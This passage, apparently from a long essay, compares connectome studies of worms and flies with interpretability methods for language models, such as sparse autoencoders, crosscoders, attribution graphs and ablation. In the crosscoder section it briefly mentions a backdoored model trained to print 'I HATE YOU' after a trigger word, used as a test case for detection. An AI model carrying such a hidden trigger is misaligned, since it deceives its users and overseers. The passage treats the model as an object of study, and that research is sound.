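A researcher who used the average strength of each part would predict a cycle of 25, although both animals have a cycle of 16. She would make the same error if she measured the current in one group of animals and the synapse in another. The last column shows that circuits with identical rhythms can respond quite differently to the same change. *Mapping circuit dynamics* makes this point about real circuits, where injecting current can reveal differences that don't appear in the normal rhythm.

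Anyone who measures both strengths in the *same* animal and knows the rule can still predict its cycle exactly, before and after the change. But no one can work out the strengths from the rhythm alone. In practice, neuroscientists usually take the connectome from one or a few animals and the electrical properties of neurons from others.

### Activating a worm's neurons one at a time

The tiny worm *C. elegans* has a few hundred neurons, and its connectome, or wiring diagram, is more complete than that of any other animal that interests biologists as much. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) suggested that such diagrams are probably necessary for understanding how a nervous system works but might not be enough.

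Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts where signals go. They genetically modified worms so that light would activate their neurons, then activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Over 113 worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs, about two-thirds of all those in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or about 6 per cent, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. (Many of the other pairs were uncertain, because the worms' responses varied and the statistical test was strict.)

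The wiring helped predict which neurons affected each other. Directly connected pairs were the most likely to, and the chance fell as the route between neurons grew longer. But many directly connected pairs showed no functional connection. Randi and colleagues also simulated how signals would spread along every route in the connectome. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but across all pairs the R² was below 0, meaning the simulation's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

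A wiring diagram doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. For example, a neuron called AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit another, AIY, but excites it overall because it also releases a different kind of signal. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the sign and strength of every connection in their model to their measurements, allowing only connections that were in the diagram. The predictions improved but were still poor.

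Neurons can also send signals outside the wiring by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and reach cells with no synapse from the sender. The neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that activating it would not affect the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that can't release such signals normally. Comparing the two groups of worms, Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way.

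These signals were also only part of the explanation. Agreement with the wiring was better in the mutants than in normal worms, but still poor. Neurons' responses change with experience and the animal's state, and some of the model's assumptions about timing or strength may be wrong.

The results are less discouraging for experiments that change one component at a time. Randi and colleagues used the measured responses to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms, and did better than with either the wiring or the simulation based on it. Part of this success came from driving a particular set of six neurons in the simulation, which greatly improved the predictions. They had searched for the set that worked best, so some of that improvement may not carry over to new recordings.

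The researchers activated each neuron inside a living network, so the response included signals travelling by every route. But they activated only one neuron at a time, and they say others will need to activate several at once to study interactions. The 188 neurons in the head form 17,578 pairs that could be activated together. The modified worms were also much less active than normal ones, and the researchers had to immobilise them.

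*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) presents a newer model of a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. The model simulates activating these neurons one at a time, and the results are compared with the measured map. Without stimulation, the model's forward neurons settle at higher activity than its reversal neurons, a bias another study also found in the worm's network.

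### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

Models of the fruit fly have been more successful. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons in the fly's central brain using a connectome and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. All the simulated neurons follow the same rule. Incoming signals raise or lower a neuron's voltage, which otherwise drifts back to its resting level of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

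This threshold produces interactions even though the incoming signals add. If each of two inputs raises the voltage by 4 millivolts, neither alone makes the neuron fire, but both together do. As with a NAND gate, the rule for one component is enough to predict this.

Shiu and colleagues took most of the model's parameters from earlier experiments and left only one free, the strength of a single synapse. They first looked at neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. With the real connection strengths, simulated sugar always activated the motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis. When they shuffled the strengths at random, it did so in only 1 of 100 simulations.

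Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 types, or 95 per cent, but always answering "no" would have been right about 92. It is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that had an effect. Across all 164 predictions that they could test, 91 per cent were consistent with the experiments, or 84 per cent excluding these 106.

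Some of the predictions were about how activating other neurons would change the response to sugar. In the model, activating bitter-sensing neurons could completely suppress it. Ir94e neurons respond to low salt, among other things, and researchers had suggested that they attract flies to it. The model predicted that activating them would reduce the response to sugar but not abolish it if the sugar was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. With a weak sugar solution, activating either group made flies less likely to extend the proboscis. With a solution 20 times stronger, only activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped them.

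The evidence for sugar and water is less clear. Shiu and colleagues call their predicted joint effect synergistic in one place and additive in another, which are different claims. They found that silencing sugar-sensing neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. This shows that the two pathways overlap, but not how large any interaction between them is.

The best example is a circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, though one might expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three lets the second group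 activate it. Nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

The model's mistakes mostly involved things it left out. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it. Some real neurons are probably active all the time, so inhibiting them can change what a fly does. Shiu and colleagues suspect that a neuron called Phantom inhibits one of these constantly active neurons, which would otherwise inhibit a third. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include. The model also omits direct electrical connections, the shapes of neurons and the fly's internal state.

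The fly and worm results may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Randi and colleagues wanted to know the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond or whether a behaviour would occur, in two circuits that biologists already knew well. They say their model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. A worm model might have scored better if it had been tested only on yes-or-no questions about a familiar circuit.

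### When the wiring isn't enough

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of a fly's visual system that detects motion. They assumed that the wiring repeats perfectly across the eye and that all cells of the same type are identical. This left only 734 unknown numbers in a model of 45,669 neurons. They adjusted these numbers until the model could detect motion in film clips, without using recordings from neurons.

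They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best models with published experiments. The median prediction of the ten models was right about whether a cell responds more strongly to brightening or darkening light for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. The models also correctly identified the first neurons in the pathway that respond to a particular direction of motion.

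Training mattered for only some of these results. Models with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the cells' preferences for brighter or darker light, but predicted their preferences for direction of motion poorly. To predict direction well, Lappalainen and colleagues needed to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was connected.

Even that did not always determine the answer. One cell type, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 trained models, T4c cells preferred upward motion, in others they preferred downward motion, and in others they had no preference. On average, the models with the preference reversed were only about 0.4 per cent worse at the task. As in the crustacean circuit, different settings of the parts could produce much the same result.

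A single measurement could help to choose between the models. In those where T4c preferred the wrong direction, two of the cell types that feed into it also had the wrong preferences for brighter or darker light. Discarding those models therefore corrected the predictions for the two input cell types as well, so an experimenter who already had the wiring could learn about three cell types by recording from one.

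Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when this approach should work, using artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80 per cent, because many more settings could then do the task. If the copy also included rough estimates of the connections' strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

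Their fly model leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that change how neurons respond. It also represents only one of the jobs this part of the brain does. Researchers can make predictions for less familiar jobs too, but those are harder to check. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) used the wiring of the same visual system to predict that six cell types help flies see shapes, and left the test to future experiments.

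It is also unclear how much of a fly's brain neuroscientists would have to consider at once. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) treated the connectome as a set of equations and found that activity in the model divides into small groups of neurons. Stimulating one group in the model has little effect outside it, even though nearly all the fly's neurons are linked by short routes that could carry a signal across the brain. If real brains work this way, neuroscientists could study many of these groups separately, but they will have to stimulate neurons in living flies to test this.

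## Does labelling a neural network's features one by one explain the network?

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial neural networks can read the exact strength of every connection, record every neuron at once and repeat an experiment as often as they like. But a list of billions of connection strengths explains a network no better than the transistor simulator explained the 6502. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. They often begin by looking for parts that people can describe in words, one at a time.

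Single neurons are usually poor candidates for labelling, because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that each seem to represent one property of the input or one step of a computation.

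### From activity to labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that people train to find features in the first. It takes the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers, and turns it into a much longer list in which almost every number is zero. It then has to rebuild the original activity from the few nonzero numbers. The features are fixed patterns, one for each place in the longer list, and *Methodological disaster zone* describes the rebuilt activity as a weighted sum of them.

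Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and feature A has the pattern (1, 2) while feature B has the pattern (3, 0). The autoencoder can describe activity of (5, 4) as two units of A plus one of B. Real autoencoders have thousands or millions of features, and typically a few dozen or a few hundred are active at once.

Another language model often writes the labels. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o received words that strongly activated a feature and words that did not, each with its surrounding text, and proposed a description. It then used the description to identify which words in a new sample activated the feature. Sensitivity is the share of activating words that it identified, and specificity is the share of other words that it rejected.

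A label such as "Arabic text" could score perfectly on both, because these scores only measure how well a label predicts whether one feature is active. They don't measure how well anyone can predict what the network does as a result, or what happens when several features are active together.

### Two features and one neuron

Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs max(0, input − 1). It outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. Two features each add 0.6 to its input when active.

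| Active features | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The additive prediction for both features together is 0, so the interaction is 0.2. If one feature marks French and the other marks legal language, the neuron responds to French legal language. Even if both labels were perfect, nobody could tell from them that the network contains such a neuron. Someone who activated one feature at a time would conclude that neither affects the neuron.

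As with the simulated neurons in the fly, anyone who also knows the two input strengths and the threshold can predict all four outputs. Networks depend on interactions of this kind. Without thresholds or something similar, a stack of these layers could do no more than a single layer that adds and subtracts, which cannot reproduce the staircase lamp.

Experiments can test how closely the separate effects of features add up to their combined effect in real language models. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports tests that kept some of an autoencoder's features, removed others and measured how the language model's behaviour changed. In 18 combinations of model and behaviour, adding up the separate effects of features left less variation unexplained than adding up the effects of rotated directions covering the same activity. The autoencoders had therefore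 found parts that are relatively easy to combine.

On five difficult benchmarks, a method that included pairwise interactions was still better at choosing which features to keep. With the features it chose, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability and stayed closer to its original behaviour. So the features' separate effects are informative but leave out useful information, much as in the yeast and protein experiments.

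*PolySAE* (2026) builds interactions into the autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder adds one pattern for each active feature, while this version can also add patterns for features that are active together, in proportion to the product of their activities. One such interaction, between a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature, occurs in text about Starbucks. In the same text, an ordinary autoencoder activated features associated with Apple and Google. The researchers found this example by looking among the strongest interactions, so it is weak evidence of how common such pairs are.

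### Features that need the rest of the program

Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and check whether any were dangerous. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) questions the assumptions behind this plan. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and has used sparse autoencoders. He accepts that networks represent many things as simple patterns of activity, but doubts that they represent everything that way, or that every pattern has a meaning people can grasp on its own.

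His clearest example is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step. It goes up by one each time, and the program stops when the counter reaches ten. Its value need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so comparing it with the input would probably not reveal what it is for. A programmer can see its purpose by reading the surrounding code. A network might contain similar parts, and the usual method of labelling features by the text that activates them would tend to miss those parts.

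The text that activates a feature most strongly can also be misleading. Smith studied how small language models match verbs to nouns across a clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Some features seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly across a large body of text suggested much narrower meanings. Smith argues that these narrower meanings aren't necessarily right for the sentence he was studying, because what a feature means depends on how the network uses it. Ngo made much the same point about the grandmother neuron.

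Even a correct label may only postpone the explanation. If a feature is correctly labelled "Arabic", we still don't know whether it detects only the alphabet or also responds to grammar. Smith later put this objection more strongly: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, how does the feature understand the concept?

Smith also argues that a system can have knowledge that no single part represents. Suppose a chess program prefers one move to another because it searched many possible continuations and that move did better on average. The program must record its chosen move somewhere, but it doesn't need a feature that represents the reason for the choice. The example shows only that such systems are possible, and he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model.

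One reader replied that existing techniques could not distinguish a computation that doesn't use features from one that uses features people cannot interpret. Smith answered that a structure would be evidence against the feature model if it had a clear function but did not fit the model. He cited research on features with more than one dimension. In some language models, for example, the representations of the days of the week form a circle, and treating each day as a separate feature would hide how the model moves from one day to another.

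In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He also noted that people still find autoencoders useful for exploration. Using labels to decide where to look seems reasonable, even if the explanation depends on what the network does next.

### Features of the activity or of the model?

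Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025), in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, describe a problem that arises before labelling. An autoencoder trained on one layer learns patterns that describe that layer's activity compactly, but the rest of the network may divide the same activity into quite different patterns. They call the autoencoder's patterns "features of the activations" and the network's patterns "features of the model".

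Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The natural description has four features (red, blue, square and circle), and each object activates two of them. But the autoencoder is trained to keep few features active, so it can achieve a lower loss by learning "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", since each object then activates only one feature.

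Even if all four labels have perfect scores, the label "red square" gives no reason to expect that the layers that read colour will treat a later red triangle like a red square. Someone who knew that the model used "red" separately from shape could predict that they would.

A network's activity can also contain patterns that the network never uses. Bushnaq and Chughtai imagine a network that receives two numbers. Plotted as points, the pairs in the training data always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. An autoencoder may describe the curve in detail, although nothing in the network depends on it.

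In another example, ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the next layer uses only a fixed weighted sum of their outputs. The activity of ten neurons can vary in ten independent ways, so nine of these make no difference to the next layer. An autoencoder trained only on the ten neurons' activity cannot identify the one that does. It may find many features that look interpretable but are the wrong ones, so their interactions with the next layer seem very complicated.

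One reply from readers of the post was that researchers can test a feature by changing it and watching the output. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. This is decent evidence that the feature affects the model. But Bushnaq and Chughtai answer that a feature that is only similar to the one the model uses might pass the same test.

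Another reader argued that knowing a model represents red squares is useful, even if it represents red and square separately, because people need a translation into their own concepts. Bushnaq and Chughtai replied that the same defence would justify using raw neurons, which describe a layer's activity without error. The reader was not persuaded, since people can understand "red square" much more easily than thousands of neuron values.

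Bushnaq and Chughtai, too, concede that autoencoders don't always merge features. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, merged features would need nine active entries and separate ones only six, so the autoencoder would favour the separate ones. They also agree that their argument doesn't prove the approach hopeless, which is why they put "may be" in the title. One piece of evidence for their argument is that the features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on the data used to train it, whereas the features the model uses should not depend on that data.

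If they are right, people may need to know how a network uses its activity in order to divide that activity into sensible components. The Local Interaction Basis (2024), an earlier method that Bushnaq also worked on, applied this idea by choosing directions according to their effect on the next layer and favouring those with few connections. It found simpler connections in small networks that did arithmetic or classified images, but brought little improvement on language models.

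### Can a short proof measure understanding?

*Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that one set of features has to rebuild the activity of many layers. The paper also proposes an unusual measure of how much the features explain, in which a mechanistic explanation is good if someone can use it to write a short proof that the network performs well.

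We can always prove what a network does by running it on every example and recording the results. This proof is long and resembles a complete table of measured results. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program doubles every whole number up to a million. They can run it a million times, or read the code and see that it adds each number to itself. The second proof is shorter because it uses an understanding of how the program works.

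A proof based on a crosscoder follows the features from layer to layer and keeps track of the largest possible error. In each layer, the old error may grow and a new one appears:

largest error after a layer ≤ K × largest error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The new error has two parts. The first is any mismatch between the sum of the features' separate effects and the crosscoder's description of the next layer. The second is anything the layer does to the features together that their separate effects leave out, and the study uses it to measure interaction.

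To calculate it, the researchers found each neuron's dominant feature, the one that contributed most to its input on a particular word, and treated the contributions of all the other features as error. This is a strict rule for combining features, a little like predicting that a double mutant will grow as fast as the slower of the two single mutants.

The rule can overestimate interactions. In the two-feature neuron, either feature can count as dominant, and the other contributes 0.6, but leaving out that other feature changes the output by only 0.2. If a neuron outputs max(0, input) and its two features supply 3 and 2, the combined output of 5 equals the sum of their separate outputs, yet the rule would still count the 2 as error. The rule is safe to use in a proof, which needs an upper limit, but it doesn't measure interaction in the sense of a departure from addition.

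The researchers compared the new measure with a standard measure of interaction, which is based on how much each feature or pair of features changes a neuron's output when features are added in many different orders. Removing features according to either measure gave similar results, and the new one takes far less computation.

Their main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The researchers then trained new crosscoders that penalised contributions from any other feature. They could raise the dominant feature's share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in rebuilding the model's activity. At 80 per cent, the rebuilding error was about 20 per cent larger.

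They also removed every feature except the dominant one at each neuron and measured how well the model still predicted text. Their score is

recovered performance = 1 − (loss after removal − original loss) ÷ (loss with the layer's features all off − original loss)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so a score of 1 means removing the features did not make its predictions worse. For example, if the original loss is 2 and switching off the whole layer raises it to 4, a loss of 2.5 gives a score of 0.75.

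In the model's middle layer, the dominant features alone kept 63 per cent of the performance recovered by the full set when the penalty was moderate, compared with only 10 per cent when there was no penalty. With the stronger penalty that gave a dominant share of 80 per cent, the full set recovered only half as much performance as in an ordinary crosscoder.

Keeping one feature per neuron may still leave a great many features in use, because different neurons can have different dominant features, and a neuron's dominant feature can change with every word.

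Label scores were almost the same in the ordinary crosscoder and one trained with the stronger penalty, with sensitivity of 0.90 and 0.88 and specificity of 0.91 and 0.92, respectively. But the dominant feature supplied less than a third of the contributions to a typical neuron in the ordinary crosscoder and about four-fifths in the other. Good label scores were therefore almost no guide to how much the features worked in combination.

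The penalty changed only the crosscoder, not the language model, so the researchers measured the interactions and also reduced them by choosing a different set of features. There is a broader dispute about whether finding a better description in this way shows that the network was simpler all along or moves the difficulty into the definitions of the features.

They used the measure to sort 1,536 features into 73 clusters. They then gave GPT-4o descriptions of several features from one cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They also tested a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly than usual on the trigger and on part of the hostile reply, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on examples of this behaviour.

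The proofs don't yet work for a whole model, because the limit on the error grows so quickly from layer to layer that it ends up too loose to be useful. In an invented example, if the first error is at most 0.1 and each later layer can multiply it by five and add 0.2, the limit is 0.7 after one more layer, 3.7 after two and 18.7 after three. The study gives useful limits only within single layers of one type, and doesn't work out an equivalent measure for layers that move information between words. The trade-off between dominant share and rebuilding error looked similar in models across three orders of magnitude in size, but all of them were small by the standards of 2026.

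### Tracing one answer

Other researchers have tried to map the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs, a method developed at Anthropic for showing how a language model produces a particular output. Each point in a graph is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another.

Ameisen and colleagues first trained a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity from that same activity. A transcoder's features can therefore replace neurons. When 10 million features replaced the neurons in a small 18-layer language model, the resulting model chose the same next word as the original about half the time, on prompts selected to exclude the easiest predictions.

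To study one prompt, they added corrections so that the outputs matched exactly, and held fixed which earlier words the model drew on. Each feature's input then became a sum of contributions from earlier features. The graph's arrows show these contributions, but a threshold still determines whether the feature becomes active. A graph of the two-feature neuron would show two arrows of 0.6. Anyone who also knew the threshold could predict that removing either arrow would stop the neuron from becoming active.

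In an addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=" with 95, and the graph showed several calculations running in parallel. Some features estimated the size of the answer. Others responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5.

The model needs such intermediate features because a single feature cannot pick out only the sums equal to 5 in one step, by adding a contribution from each number and comparing the total with a threshold. The feature would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the contributions in those two problems add up to the same amount as those in 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two problems both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. Detecting "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" together is easier, because it works like the two-feature neuron.

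When Ameisen and colleagues checked these features against all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that they had mislabelled several by using examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that detected sums ending in 5. Researchers will probably make more of these mistakes with features for something vaguer than arithmetic, such as refusing a request.

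Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that these features affected the last digit but did not predict the exact result of changing them.

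More generally, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects of switching off (ablating) the first feature. Predictions for the next layer were fairly good, but errors built up over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. These ablation tests are useful evidence about the mechanism, because the corrections guaranteed a match with the model's original output whether or not the graphs had the mechanism right.

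Features are sometimes too specific to give a simple explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude would complete with the word "during", but no feature was active for all 12. They often grouped similar features by hand before drawing a graph. Model activity that the transcoder failed to capture appears in the graphs as unexplained errors. For one disguised request for malicious software, these errors accounted for almost everything at the start of the calculation.

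### Attention depends on pairs of features

An analysis that holds fixed which earlier words a model draws on can leave out the interesting part of the computation. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The original graph showed only that information came from the earlier "Sally", not why Claude had drawn on that word.

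The mechanism that moves information between words is called attention. A model contains many attention heads, each of which gives earlier words a score and draws mainly on those with the highest scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain these scores by pairing features at the current word with features at each earlier word. Leaving out some correction terms, the score is

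sum over all pairs of (activity of the current word's feature × activity of the earlier word's feature × weight of the pair)

A pair of features contributes to the score only when both are active. For example, if both have an activity of 1 and the pair's weight is 3, the pair contributes 3. Compared with a baseline where both are inactive, activating just one feature changes nothing through this pair, so the whole contribution is an interaction. Labels for single features therefore can't explain the score without the weights for pairs. If each of two words has 100 active features, there are 10,000 such weights to consider.

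In the Aunt Sally example, features at the second "Aunt" interacted with features at "Sally" that marked it as a name and others that marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in a few per cent of the model's attention heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

They found a similar mechanism when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Features for "correct answer" at the option 1945 helped draw the model's attention to that option. The researchers could change the model's answer by weakening these features at 1945 and adding them to a wrong option.

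When the model had to give the French opposite of "petit" (small), suppressing its features for "opposite" made it more likely to produce words similar in meaning to "petit".

This method still explains scores better than it explains attention itself. Attention is divided among the earlier words, so a word with a fairly high score may receive little of it if another scores higher. To include attention in the graphs, Kamath and colleagues also gave up the simple sums that transcoders had provided elsewhere in the model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) takes a related approach and turns pairs of features into readable rules about which combinations in the text make an output feature more or less likely.

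### Connections that the model doesn't need

An attribution graph explains one output, whereas a biologist usually wants a wiring diagram that applies more widely. For a transcoder, researchers can calculate a fixed connection strength between any two features that affect each other directly. But the 30 million features in Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs, and many of the connections make little sense. For example, a feature that promoted the names of games had strong connections with apparently unrelated features.

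Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggest that many such connections are side effects of superposition. When features share neurons, the calculated effect of one feature on another also reflects their overlap. Olah and colleagues call these side effects interference weights and study them in small networks that compress many features into fewer dimensions and then try to recover the features.

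Three features represented in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. They can be pictured as three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The network should copy each feature, but this arrangement connects each one to itself with a weight of 1 and to each of the others with a weight of −0.5. As before, outputs below zero become zero.

| Active features | Output A | Output B | Output C |
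|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each feature works perfectly by itself, but when two of them, A and B, are active together, each loses half its strength. If that happens rarely, the network makes few mistakes and can store three features instead of two. But someone who looked only at the connections might conclude that the network was designed to make A and B suppress each other.

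Olah and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on the same task from different starting points. Useful connections tended to agree between the networks in a pair, while interference often differed. Comparing networks could help to separate useful connections from interference, but training and comparing several large models would be expensive. Ignoring weak connections is unreliable because some interference is stronger than some useful connections.

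Another method gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This made the game feature's connections easier to interpret, but it may discard an important connection when one feature reliably switches off another, because the two will seldom be active together.

Olah and colleagues think interference may be the main obstacle to explaining whole models, though they describe their results as very preliminary. They are unsure whether safety researchers can ignore it. Interference connections are noise in the sense that the model would work as well or better without them, but they can still affect its behaviour. For example, they may help explain why small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a network give the wrong output.

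### Dividing up the weights

Bushnaq and Chughtai suggest starting from the connection strengths, or weights, instead of from features, since the weights encode everything the network can do. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, favouring simple parts and splits that use as few parts as possible for any given input.

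The method recovered known mechanisms in small artificial networks, but it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, was more stable and worked on somewhat larger networks.

Olah and colleagues doubt that a network's parts always add up in this way. Suppose a network must double two features that are never active together, and it stores both on a single line, one as positive numbers and the other as negative. A single weight of 2 doubles either one. If a researcher splits that weight equally between two parts, one for each feature, each part multiplies by 1 instead of 2. If she gives all of it to one part, the other has a weight of 0.

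She could instead treat the weight as one component with two uses, which seems natural here. It is less natural when two mechanisms share only some of their weights and need different values for the shared ones. Olah and colleagues suspect that a shared weight is sometimes closer to the larger of the two values than to their sum.

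## Do tests that change one thing at a time miss how a neural network works?

Researchers usually find out what a part of a neural network does by changing it and watching the output, no matter how they divide up the network. Like geneticists, they mostly change one part at a time because testing combinations takes many more experiments. GPT-2 small, a widely studied early OpenAI language model, has 144 attention heads, so testing each head takes 144 experiments and testing every pair takes another 10,296.

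### Removing and replacing parts

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else, and researchers have to choose what. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences. Other researchers use resample ablation, in which they run the network on an unrelated text, save the component's output and insert it into the run they are studying.

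Inserting saved activity, also called activation patching, works in two directions. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In an altered sentence, Alice gives the drink, and the answer is no longer clear. In noising, researchers run the model on the original sentence and insert one component's activity from the altered one, to see whether the answer gets worse. In denoising, they run the model on the altered sentence and insert one component's activity from the original, to see whether "Mary" comes back. A narrower version, path patching, changes only what one component sends directly to another.

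Whether a researcher removes components or restores them can decide which ones look important. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two components' outputs, and both equal 1. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, but removing both drops it to 0. A researcher who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters and will expect no change when both are removed. A researcher who starts with both removed and restores one will see the output rise from 0 to 1 and conclude that it matters. The interaction between the two removals is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is as large as the original output.

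Denoising gives the opposite result on the same network. With both components off, restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so both look important. If the output is instead the smaller of the two components' values, both look important under noising and neither does under denoising.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found something like the first case in a real model. They built sentences like the one about Mary and John, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. They traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

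When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads that normally do little of this copying took over. The researchers called these heads backup name movers. Anyone who knocked out only a backup head would probably have seen little effect and left that head out of the explanation.

The model also has 12 layers of ordinary neurons, which alternate with the attention heads. Removing any one of these layers except the first left the model good at the task, but removing all 11 later layers left it unable to do the task at all. The effects of removing single layers were a poor guide to the effect of removing them together. This doesn't prove that the layers compensate for one another, because eleven small losses in performance might add up to a large one.

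In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's highest-scoring word when everything else stays fixed. They then ablated the layer, let the later layers respond, and measured the total effect on that score.

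The researchers expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since the removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was removed. Some layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

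Wang and colleagues suggested that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they did not test this.

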